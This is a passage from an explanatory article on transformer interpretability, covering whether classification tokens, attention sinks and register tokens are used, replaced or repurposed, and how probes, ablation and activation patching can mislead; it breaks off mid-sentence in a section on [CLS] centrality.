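# Neural network components that go unused or take on another job: classification tokens, attention sinks, registers and early attention

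## What were classification tokens, registers and attention heads built to do?

A transformer is a neural network that turns its input into a sequence of vectors and lets those vectors exchange information through an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Most language models and many image classifiers now use some version of it.

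Transformer designers intend one extra vector to summarise the whole input, attention to retrieve whatever is relevant, and other extra vectors to serve as scratch space. Training adjusts the network's numbers to improve its outputs without enforcing these roles, so a part can go unused or take on different work as long as the outputs are good. Researchers have found a fair number of such cases in both vision and language models, and recognising them requires knowing what each part was for.

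### Tokens, layers and attention

A token is one position in the sequence, together with the vector that the network keeps there. In a language model, a token starts out as a word or a piece of a word. The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), is the version for images. It cuts a picture into small squares, and each square becomes a patch token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares 16 pixels wide, gives 196 patch tokens. A learned linear map turns each square's pixels into a vector (768 numbers long in the smallest of the paper's three models), and the network adds a learned position vector to encode where the square was.

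The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in that smallest model. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector, so a token's vector at any depth is the sum of its starting value and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and point out that information stays in it until a later layer removes it.

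Attention is the only route by which information gets from one token to another. Each layer runs several attention heads side by side (the original transformer had eight), and together they update token *i* like this:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h W_O^h \sum_j A_{ij}^h\, v_j^h, \qquad A_{ij}^h = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^h \cdot k_j^h}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}\right)$$

- $x_i$ is the residual-stream vector at token *i*, *h* numbers the heads, and *j* runs over all the tokens, including *i* itself.
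- $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the query, key and value. Each head computes them from the vectors at *i* and *j* with its own learned matrices. The query stands for what token *i* is looking for, the key for what token *j* offers, and the value vector is what token *j* contributes if token *i* attends to it.
- $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the dot product, which is large when query and key match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with that length.
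- $M_{ij}$ is the mask: 0 where token *i* may attend to token *j*, and minus infinity where it may not.
- Softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that are never negative and sum to one over *j*.
- $W_O^h$ maps the head's result back to the full width of the residual stream.

Real networks also rescale the vectors around each step, which the formula leaves out. If a token can attend to three others and the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

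Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one whatever the scores are, so the full weight is distributed among the tokens even when none is a good match. Token *j* adds its value vector, multiplied by its attention weight, to token *i*, so a token with a tiny value vector can receive most of the attention and change almost nothing.

Vision transformers and text encoders let every token attend to every other. Models that generate text learn by predicting the next token, so if tokens could attend to later ones, the model would have access to the answer. A causal mask prevents this by setting $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity whenever *j* comes after *i*. The first token can then attend only to itself. If that token is the same for every text, its vector at each layer is also the same for every text. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) write in *BOS Summary* that the vector later tokens keep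 attending to carries no information about the input.

### The job of each part

The classification token, written [CLS], comes from the text encoder BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, put it at the front of every sequence and used its final vector as the "aggregate sequence representation". In pre-training, they used that vector for one task, predicting whether the second of two passages really followed the first, as it did in half the examples. For any other classification task, users attach a small classifier to the vector and train the whole network a little further. The researchers note in a footnote that without this extra training the vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence.

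Dosovitskiy and colleagues said they used the classification token for images to stay as close as possible to the original transformer. They place a learned vector in front of the patch tokens, and a classifier reads that token's vector after the last layer. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) gives another reason for the token, which is that the network can maintain a global representation and refine it at every layer. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the token is meant to attend to the most relevant parts of the picture, such as a cat's head, tail and whiskers. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call the usual view the patch integration assumption. On this view, the final [CLS] vector is a weighted average of patch features, so a plot of the attention weights shows which parts of the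 image the model relied on.

Very little in the architecture supports this. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, observe that the token has a distinct purpose yet goes through exactly the same operations as the patches. It differs in how it starts, as a learned vector instead of pixels, and in what happens at the end, where a classifier or a training objective uses its final vector. Most pre-training methods apply the objective to [CLS] alone, some apply it only to patches, and others train each with a separate objective. The classifier would work equally well whether the network built its summary gradually over twelve layers or assembled all of it in the last one.

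The alternative to the extra token is average pooling, which averages the final patch vectors. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) treats the two as the standard ways to get one vector for a whole image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that they worked about equally well when each had a suitable learning rate. Their first attempt at pooling had performed very badly, but they traced the entire gap to the learning rate, as their appendix explains. *An Introduction to Transformers* nevertheless credits them with finding that the token performs better.

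*Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reached the same result and dropped the token to save memory. With 256 patches, [CLS] is the 257th token, and Google's TPU chips pad the count to a multiple of 128, so one extra token could increase memory use by up to 50%. Other designers prefer pooling because an average does not depend on where an object is in the picture. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) lists Swin Transformer and CPVT among the models that pool, and CeiT and T2T-ViT among those that keep the token. It reports that pooling improved CPVT's accuracy. These examples suggest that image classification does not require [CLS], but they don't show what the token does in a network that has one.

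The start token of a language model marks where a text begins and gives the model a position from which to predict the first word. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama and Mistral models begin every sequence with a start token, while Qwen and Pythia models do not.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues introduced register tokens in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), after noticing that large vision transformers were already using some background patches to hold information about the whole image. Registers are a few extra learned tokens that the network can use instead to "store, process and retrieve" such information. They enter the sequence just as [CLS] does, and the model discards them at the output. Memory Transformer, a 2020 translation model, already had a similar mechanism. Registers can now be a standard component. For example, *ViT-5*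 (2026), an updated vision transformer, includes four of them at every model size.

Attention was meant to give even the first layers a short path between any two positions, which Vaswani and colleagues saw as one of the design's main advantages. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, so it needs more steps to connect words that are further apart. One attention layer connects them directly, so opposite corners of an image can exchange information in the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers of trained networks do spread their attention over most of the image. Others attend to nearby positions and may do the same work as the early layers of a convolutional network, an older design that builds up its representation of an image from small neighbourhoods. Attention weights alone don't show whether the output would be worse without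 those heads.

Nobody designed attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their content. In language models, the sink is usually the first token. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) recounts that Xiao and colleagues found and named the pattern in models that others had already trained. In the experiments of *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), models trained without a start token still formed a sink at the first position, though a slightly weaker one. Attention heads were designed to match a query against keys and retrieve what is relevant, so it is puzzling that some put most of their weight on a token with no relevant content.

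### Three roles of a token

A token can take in information from other tokens (gathering), supply information to them (being read), and provide the final vector that the output layer uses (readout). The claim that "the network bypasses [CLS]" could refer to any of these three roles. The design allows each kind of token a different mix of them.

| Token | Gathering | Being read | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
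| [CLS] in a vision transformer | yes, the main purpose | possible, but not the purpose | yes |
| Patch token | yes | yes | with average pooling, or in tasks that label each region |
| Register token | yes | yes | normally no |
| Start token under a causal mask | impossible | yes | only to predict the first word |

A token can have one of these roles without the others. The start token gathers no information from other tokens, yet later tokens may attend to it more than to anything else. A [CLS] token could be essential as the readout even if no patch takes information from it. Evidence about one role should not count as evidence about the others, and papers do not always state which role their experiments test.

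### Unused, replaceable, repurposed

A part is *unused* if changing it does not alter the output. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) blocked the attention of image tokens to [CLS] and measured how many image tokens still pointed to the correct class in the last layer. The share did not change, but it fell from about 61% to 0.1% when they instead blocked attention among the image tokens. If the output is taken to be the class information in the image tokens, [CLS] was unused as a source for those tokens. It was still used as the readout, since the classifier reads only [CLS].

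A part is *replaceable* if the network can recover from elsewhere what the experimenter removed. Peng and colleagues removed the start token from Llama-3.1-8B and counted how often a head gave the first position more than 0.3 of its attention. Across all layers, the rate fell from 94% to 89%. Excluding the first two layers, it was 95% with or without the start token, because whatever word now came first had become the sink. Mistral-7B did not recover, and its rate fell from 87% to 2%. A part that is replaceable in one model may therefore not be replaceable in another.

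A part is *repurposed* if it does a job its designers did not build it for. The background patch tokens that led Darcet and colleagues to propose registers are the standard case. A patch token is meant to describe its own small square of the image, but these came to hold information about the whole image.

The first two of these are easy to confuse. If an experimenter removes a part and performance doesn't drop, the part may have been doing nothing, or another part may have taken over its job. Telling these two cases apart takes more than one kind of test.

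People who work with trained models need to know whether a part's name describes what it does, and where to read a model's state. Someone who plots the attention of [CLS] over a photograph and treats the bright patches as an explanation of the model's output is trusting the name, as is someone who assumes that a head uses a word because it attends to it. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on internal vectors, has to take its vector from some token at some layer, and so does a monitor that flags behaviour of concern while a model runs. Choosing that token by its name or by attention weights can lead them to a bad place. For example, the start token of a causal language model often draws more attention than any other, but a probe placed there would receive the same vector for every text.

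## How can one tell whether a network uses a component?

Researchers use four kinds of evidence: attention weights, the size of a token's contribution, linear probes, and interventions that change a component to measure the effect on the output. Each measures something different, so a component can look important in one test and unused in another.

| Evidence | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
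|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | What share of its attention does a head give this token? | Whether the token adds anything sizeable |
| Contribution (weight times value vector) | How long a vector does the token add to another token? | Whether later layers respond to that vector |
| Linear probe | Can a simple classifier recover a property from this vector? | Whether the network uses the property |
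| Ablation | Does the output change without this part? | Whether another part made up for the loss |
| Shuffling or activation patching | Does the output follow this vector when it comes from another input? | Whether the same information also sits elsewhere |

Attention weights, contributions and probes all rely on observing the network without changing it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such observations establish associations but cannot support causal claims. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. A probe might predict refusal from one layer's activations even if that layer doesn't compute refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusals. If changing the activations leads to more refusals, that supports a causal claim, but only for the kinds of prompt the researchers tried,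 and other mechanisms might produce refusals too.

### Attention weight against contribution

The contribution of token *j* to token *i* is the length of the weighted value vector that a head adds, after the output matrix has mapped it:

$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j \rVert .$$

Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its attention on a start token whose mapped value vector has length 0.1, and the other 0.05 on a word whose mapped value vector has length 4. The start token adds a vector of length 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 to the head's output, and the word adds one of length 0.05 × 4 = 0.20. The word's contribution is about twice as large, although it gets only a nineteenth as much attention.

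Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT (*Attention is Not Only a Weight*, 2020). They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and compared weights with contributions in all 144 heads. The classification token [CLS], the separator token [SEP] that marks the end of a passage, and punctuation marks received large weights but generally contributed little. For [SEP], weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads tended to attend to it more where its vector was shorter. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS] and close to zero for ordinary words. This helps explain why Clark and colleagues had earlier found that changing the attention on [SEP] made no difference to BERT's predictions of hidden words.

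A token with a small attention weight can also contribute more than one with a large weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) points out that a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 adds twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

Contribution is therefore a better measure than weight, but it can also mislead. Two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long vector can point in a direction that no later layer responds to. A tiny contribution shows that the head takes little from that token, but the attention may still have had an effect, because weight on one token leaves less for the others.

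### What a probe can show

To build a linear probe, a researcher collects a token's vectors at some layer for many inputs, labels each with the property of interest, and fits a linear classifier. High accuracy on new inputs means that the property is present in a form that a linear classifier can detect. But the classifier isn't part of the network, and the network's later layers may not use the property. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it could be in a nonlinear form or spread over several tokens when the probe uses only one.

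Probes can also succeed for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing, and even some causal analyses, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a neuroscience study that scanned a dead salmon with MRI and, using standard statistics, found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. An easy check is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

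A researcher can turn a probe into a test of use by erasing what it reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on models' internal mechanisms, describes this as amnesic probing: remove the information about a property from the vector and see whether the model behaves differently. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) applies the idea to a vision transformer with a probe for how far away things are. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the edited vector is

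$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

The experiment repeats the edit with ten random directions, because removing any direction might do some damage. Erasure can still leave traces of the property or remove other information too.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found that a network may not need information that can be decoded from it. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but erasing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. When they instead blocked the second layer's attention from the closing bracket to its partner, accuracy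 on distant pairs fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link.

Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the queries and keys, and there the depth directions did help the second layer find the right bracket. So it is safer to call these directions unnecessary than to conclude that the network ignores depth.

The gap also appears in much larger models. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on pictures such as a blue banana. The models sometimes answered "yellow". Probes on early layers recovered the colour in the picture about equally well whether the answer was right or wrong. When the models answered wrongly, they had the information but relied on what bananas usually look like instead.

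### Changing a part and watching the output

Ablation replaces a component's contribution with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on an unrelated input. Shuffling swaps a token's vector among several inputs, so the network finishes processing each input with a vector from another. Activation patching does the same with two chosen inputs that usually differ in only one respect.

Patching and shuffling have an advantage over zeroing a component. If zeroing makes the output worse, the component may have carried relevant information, or zeroing it may have disrupted everything downstream. In a patching experiment, the researcher can predict the new answer. For example, if the researcher copies a vector from the run on a picture of two objects into the run on a picture of one, and the network now answers "two", the later layers must have used something in that vector.

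### A network that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used probes and patching on a vision transformer trained to count. The model, ViT-B/32, has 12 layers and divides images into square patches 32 pixels wide. It had already learned to classify photographs, and they trained it further on artificial images of one to ten black shapes, with 100 images for each count. Each shape was one patch or a row of three, aligned with the patch grid so that every patch was entirely black or entirely empty. The model reached 100% accuracy on training and test images.

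The main example uses two images. The clean one has a square and a rectangle, and the model answers 2. The corrupted one has only the square, and the model answers 1. In six experiments, Huang and Chang copied vectors at one layer at a time and measured how the scores for "1" and "2" changed:

1. They copied the rectangle's tokens from the clean run into the corrupted run. The answer changed from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers.
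2. They copied the empty patches from the corrupted run over the rectangle in the clean run. The answer changed from 2 to 1, again only in the early layers.
3. They copied the square's token from the clean run into the corrupted run. The square was in both images, so nothing should have changed if the token described only its own patch. In the middle layers, the answer changed from 1 to 2.
4. They copied the square's token the other way, and in the middle layers the answer changed from 2 to 1.
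5. They copied [CLS] from the clean run into the corrupted run. The answer changed from 1 to 2 only in the final layers.
6. They copied [CLS] the other way, and the answer changed from 2 to 1, also only in the final layers.

They then trained probes at every layer to predict the total count from one object token, one background token or [CLS]. The probe results barely agree with the patching results.

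| Layers | Count decodable from object tokens | Patching object tokens changes the answer | Count decodable from [CLS] | Patching [CLS] changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | poorly | yes, if it adds or removes an object | poorly | no |
| Middle | weakly, but rising | yes, even for an object in both images | above 90% | no |
| Final | above 90% | no | above 90% | yes |

In the middle layers, copying the object tokens could change the answer, while copying [CLS] had no effect. Probes read the count much more accurately from [CLS], so anyone relying on them would have picked it as the place where the network stores the count. By the final layers, probes could read the count very accurately from the object tokens, but the answer no longer depended on those tokens.

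Huang and Chang suggest that attention in the middle layers is still moving information from the object tokens into [CLS]. A count copied into [CLS] at that stage would have little effect, because later layers keep adding information from the other image's patches. They present this as a preliminary account and did not test it by blocking the attention.

The object tokens push the answer towards the clean image's count but don't seem to hold an exact count. In one case, the clean image had three shapes and the corrupted image kept only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's tokens from the clean image moved the answer from 1 to 2 at the eighth and ninth layers, but never to 3. With four shapes, copying the tokens for the rectangle and one square moved the answer from 1 to 3 at the seventh and eighth layers, to 2 at the ninth, and back to 1 after that.

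Huang and Chang examined 20 image pairs and report that the pattern was general, but they ran all the pairs through a single trained model. The images are also far simpler than photographs, where objects overlap and cross patch boundaries. The probes were trained on only about 750 images, and each input vector had 768 numbers, so a shortage of data could explain some of the weak decodability in the middle layers. It can't explain all of it, because the [CLS] probes did well with the same number of images.

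Experiments on more realistic pictures give this some support. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used benchmarks such as Waterbirds, which pastes photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. They ran each picture through the network with and without a misleading cue, such as the background, and then replaced the cue's own patch vectors, one layer at a time, with those from the run without it. This undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but little of it in late layers. The difference between the two runs had started to spread beyond the cue's own patches well before the swap stopped working. As in the first two counting experiments, a patch's content matters early on, but its influence is later carried elsewhere.

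### How interventions mislead

An intervention can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of harm this can involve. Deletion removes information about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing inserts a value that makes later layers respond as if the input were different, or that is unlike any value from training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. They tested this on the language model GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, so most of the damage from zeroing came from the choice of zero as the replacement.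 The best constant also did 33.0% as much damage as substituting the component's average value, and 17.7% as much as substituting its value from another input.

The choice between zeroing an output and replacing it with its average matters a great deal for start tokens and registers, whose output may hardly vary between inputs. Suppose a register adds the same vector to every patch in every image. Zeroing that vector removes something later layers have always received, so accuracy could collapse even though the register carried no information about the image. Replacing the register's output with its average would change nothing.

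Patching can create unrealistic vectors when it copies only some of the numbers from one real vector into another. Suppose all natural vectors lie in a disc of radius *r* around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.41*r* from the origin and so outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this and shows that several common methods move vectors away from their natural range. Often the change is harmless because later layers don't respond to it. In the worrying cases, it activates a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, and the network gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

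How often that happens isn't settled. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for successful interventions that relied on individual units being active outside their normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% did. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, using a method that searches for a direction that produces the desired answer after researchers have excluded the obvious directions. Ordinary patching of whole vectors seems fairly safe by this measure, though the check can miss unusual combinations of units that are each within their normal range.

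Another problem is that the rest of the network can compensate when a component is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer often increased its own effect on the answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the favoured word, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these reactions offset about 70% of the drop in that word's score. Earlier researchers had suspected that such compensation came from dropout, a training technique that encourages backups by switching off random parts of the network, but this model was trained without it.

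Researchers call this self-repair. A part's direct effect is what it adds to the correct word's score with everything else held fixed. To measure self-repair, researchers compare this effect with the drop in score when they remove the part and let later layers react. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later parts have repaired 0.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair for single heads on ordinary text, but the repair was incomplete and varied widely from word to word. Perhaps 30% of it was a side effect of normalisation. Language models rescale the residual stream vector before computing the output, and removing a head tends to shorten that vector, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda advise against removing a head by setting its output to zero, which disturbs the vector's length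 most.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything is being repaired. They gradually varied the strength of an important unit's signal in four language models that were judging statements true or false. Of the 81 units they examined, 68 changed roughly linearly as the signal weakened, whereas backups should have stayed inactive until the signal was lost. In the intact model, 52 of those 68 had been opposing the signal, and removing the signal also removed their opposition.

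The two accounts lead to different readings of the same ablation. If one unit adds 1.0 to a score and another responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the first lowers the score by 0.3, which correctly measures the pair's net contribution. If a backup takes over instead, the small drop understates how much the network relied on the ablated part. Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence for counterweights, but only from one narrow task and one well-studied circuit in GPT-2, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted their account.

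Redundant parts can look unused when removed one at a time, even if no other part reacts to the removal. Suppose two parts each produce a 1, and the output is the larger of the two values. Setting either value to zero leaves the output at 1, so each part looks unused, but setting both to zero lowers the output to 0.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a real case in the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three heads are mainly responsible for supplying the right name. Removing all three changed the model's margin in favour of that name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part in any measurement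 that examines one part at a time in the intact network. They therefore remove the main parts first, then look for others whose removal now matters. This found the known backups far more reliably than scores from the intact model.

Patching too few tokens can also make a layer seem not to matter when it does. Researchers studying language models often patch only the last token, where the model produces its answer. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did this in their vision-language models, it flipped 0–1% of the answers. Patching the whole sequence at the same layers flipped 60–84%, and nearly all of that effect came from the image tokens.

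### Telling an unused part from a replaceable one

If ablating a part has no effect, a researcher should make two more checks before calling it unused: whether the output stays the same when the part's value is replaced with one from a different input, and whether ablating the part still has no effect when the parts most likely to replace it are ablated too. If removing them all together does much more harm than the sum of removing each separately, the part was replaceable. Showing that a part is repurposed requires evidence of its new job, such as the third and fourth counting experiments, where a token for one square changed the count for the whole image.

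It is still unclear whether the counting model uses the count in its middle-layer [CLS] token. The count could be decoded from the token, but copying the token did not change the answer. Later layers may ignore that count, or they may use it but be able to rebuild it from the image patches. Repeating the copying with attention from [CLS] to the patches blocked in all later layers would help to distinguish these explanations. If the answer then followed the copied token, the count in [CLS] was usable, and the network had been replacing it in the original experiment.

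## Does a vision transformer build its answer in the classification token?

Designers intended [CLS] to gather evidence layer by layer. If it does, class information in the token should grow with depth, and researchers have confirmed this in many models. Swapping the token for another image's halfway through the network should also ruin the answer, but it usually doesn't.

### Class information grows in both [CLS] and the patches

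In *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, Krishna Kumar (2025) trained linear probes on [CLS] at every layer of three pretrained networks, ViT-S and ViT-B (12 layers each) and ViT-L (24 layers). The probes classified images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into its 1,000 classes. In ViT-B, their accuracy rose at every layer, from 2% after the first to 26% after the fifth, 60% after the ninth and 84% after the twelfth. Probes trained on scrambled labels stayed close to chance (0.1%), so the real probes were using class information in [CLS].

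Vilas and colleagues found a similar rise without training any probes. They applied each network's own final classifier to the vectors at earlier layers and recorded how high the correct class ranked. With |*C*| classes, a token's identifiability score is

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{number of classes ranked above the correct one}}{|C|},$$

so a score of 1 means that the correct class came first. The average score rose over the layers in all seven networks they tested, for image tokens as well as for [CLS].

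*Teaching Matters* (2022), a comparison of training methods, sorted 5,000 ImageNet images into 50 clusters by their vectors at each layer and checked how well the clusters matched the true classes. In a network trained on labels, clusters based on the average patch vector improved at earlier layers than clusters based on [CLS]. In networks trained by other methods, the two matched the classes about equally well for the first seven layers, but the patch clusters did worse in the last layers.

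Vilas and colleagues also looked at which steps add the class information. In most of their networks, the feed-forward layers' influence on the tokens' predictions peaked just before the end, usually in the next-to-last layer, while the influence of attention peaked in the last. A likely reason is that nothing can move from the patches to [CLS] after the last attention step, so whatever the final feed-forward layer adds to a patch can't affect the output. In the one network that averaged its patches instead of reading [CLS], the final feed-forward layer had the most influence. These results fit a network that computes the class in its patches and transfers the result to [CLS] at the end, though the measurements alone don't establish it.

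### Keeping [CLS] out until the last layer

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, suspected that [CLS] does little until the end of the network after they noticed that patches keep representing mostly their own part of the image. One feature in the fifth layer of ViT-B/16 responded to the gravel around a lizard but not to the lizard, even though every patch can draw on every other patch through attention. Features stopped being local in the last layer, where one that responded to shopping carts was active almost evenly across the whole image.

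To test the idea, they ran the patches through the first 11 layers of the trained network without [CLS]. Before layer 12 they put the token back, with a value computed by running [CLS] through the network on its own. That value was the same for every image, so all the image information in the final [CLS] vector had to arrive in the last layer. Without retraining, the network still classified 78.61% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 84.20% normally.

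The loss of 5.6 percentage points may overstate what [CLS] contributes in the first 11 layers. The reinserted token had attended only to itself, and the patches had lost a token they normally attend to, so the network was in a state that never occurs in training. Some of the damage could be what Li and Janson call spoofing.

Ghiasi and colleagues then applied the [CLS] classifier, unchanged, to the final vector of each patch. It was right 75.75% of the time on average, and 80.16% of the time at the best patch position. Training doesn't require this, because the classifier reads only [CLS] during training. They attribute the result to the last layer working like average pooling. The layer applies the same operations to every token, so whatever brings image-wide information into [CLS] also brings it into the patches.

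They conclude that [CLS] captures global information mostly in the last layer. Krishna Kumar's probes don't support that for a network of the same size, where they reached 81% accuracy one layer before the end, so most of the class information was already in [CLS]. Their experiment does show that the network can work without the earlier build-up, because one layer is enough to fill a blank [CLS] from the patches.

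### Shuffling [CLS] between images

In *Lab Note* in January 2026, a researcher writing as lrast tried a less disruptive test on five pretrained networks. lrast ran ImageNet images in random batches of 128 and shuffled the [CLS] vectors within each batch at one layer. The network produced every shuffled vector from a real image, unlike the value that Ghiasi and colleagues inserted. lrast then compared the accuracy of the network's output with that of a linear probe on the unshuffled [CLS] at the same layer.

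In all five networks, probe accuracy rose gradually with depth, but shuffling [CLS] hardly affected the output before the last layers. In CLIP, it had little effect even there. This is a stronger result than if [CLS] had been blanked, because by the middle layers a shuffled [CLS] contains evidence for the wrong class, which later layers have to remove or outweigh.

The networks differ in how they were trained and in what the classifier reads, which affects how to interpret the test.

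| Network | Training | Tokens the classifier reads |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | image labels | [CLS] |
| DeiT-B, distilled | image labels and a convolutional network's outputs | [CLS] and a second, "distillation" token, averaged |
| BEiT-B | reconstructing hidden patches, then image labels | [CLS], depending on the settings |
| DINOv2-B | unlabelled images | [CLS] joined to the patch average |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | images with captions | patch average only |

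If the classifier also reads other tokens, a network could stay accurate after a shuffle even if [CLS] mattered. lrast therefore removed the classifier's other inputs in DeiT and DINOv2. Without the patch average, DINOv2 lost roughly the same amount of accuracy whichever layer [CLS] was shuffled in, whereas DeiT without its second token lost accuracy only when the shuffle was in a late layer. Once [CLS] was the classifier's only input, shuffling it in the last layer reduced accuracy to chance, which confirms that the shuffle worked.

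lrast describes CLIP as an extreme case in which the network never uses the information in [CLS]. But this is a result about the classifier attached for the experiment. CLIP's own image embedding, the vector that its training matches to captions, comes from the final [CLS] vector. The wrapper in the experiment averaged the patches instead, and CLIP's training puts no direct pressure on their final vectors. That probably explains why the accuracy was poor, and why a probe on the final [CLS] did better than the patch average.

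In the CLIP experiment, patches don't seem to get much class information from [CLS]. The classifier excluded [CLS], so shuffling it could change the output only through patches that had taken information from it, but shuffling had little effect at any layer.

lrast also repeated the measurement by Vilas and colleagues on ViT-B/16. At layer 5, identifiability was about 95%, although the accuracy was only around 10%. With 1,000 classes, a score of 0.95 puts the correct class about fiftieth, so identifiability can make an early [CLS] look much closer to a finished answer than it is. Probes trained separately for each layer did much better than the network's final classifier, which suggests that the class information changes form on its way up. This may be one reason why early evidence for the wrong class does so little harm.

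### Shuffled tokens recover

The first note concludes that the network never uses the class information in early [CLS] tokens. A month later, lrast published a second note whose results support a weaker conclusion. This time lrast shuffled [CLS] at one layer of ViT-B/16 and applied the original probes at every layer to see how quickly the right class information returned. The images came from a small version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

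At the shuffled layer, probe accuracy fell almost to chance. The earliest and latest layers recovered well even when the shuffle was only one layer earlier. The middle layers recovered more slowly, and shuffles further back still lowered their probe accuracy. So a middle-layer [CLS] depends on what earlier layers put there. Some of the drop could come from leftover evidence about the other image, though, since the probes weren't trained on such mixtures.

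lrast's interpretation is that the network does use the information in [CLS] but can undo the damage, because the same information is spread across the image tokens. By the definitions used earlier, this makes the early contents of [CLS] *replaceable*, not unused. A probe on a middle-layer [CLS] can then predict the network's answer without reading the place where the answer comes from. Both the token's contents and the answer depend on the patches.

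The second note also tests how well [CLS] extracts information from the patches. For each of the last four layers of DINOv2, lrast replaced the incoming [CLS] with a random vector from a distribution trained for this purpose, ran the layer, and trained a small network to decode the class from the result. The random vectors gave much better accuracy than the real [CLS] in the first two of these layers, but the real token was as good or better in the last two. Keeping the real [CLS] in the sequence alongside the random vector made almost no difference, which is further evidence that the patches already hold the information in [CLS].

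This comparison favours the random vectors, because lrast optimised them for immediate decoding, while DINOv2's training only requires [CLS] to be readable at the end. lrast calls the results preliminary and reports that the choice of starting weights helped the earlier layers and hurt the last one. lrast also notes, in the description of the code in *Investigations into the information content and causal impact of CLS tokens*, that two of the project's notebooks lack a script to reproduce their results.

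The main pattern matches Huang and Chang's counting network, however, where probes could also read [CLS] well before it affected the answer.

### How central is [CLS]?

Krishna Kumar makes a bolder claim, which is that better networks bypass [CLS] and rely on a consensus among the patches. The main evidence is a measure called [CLS] centrality. For each layer, average the attention weights over the heads to get a matrix *P*, in which $P_{ij}$ is the share of token *i*'s attention that goes to token *j*. Then imagine a random walk over the tokens that moves from *i* to *j* with probability $P_{ij}$. In the long run, the walk spends a fixed share $\pi_j$ of its steps at token *j*, and these shares satisfy

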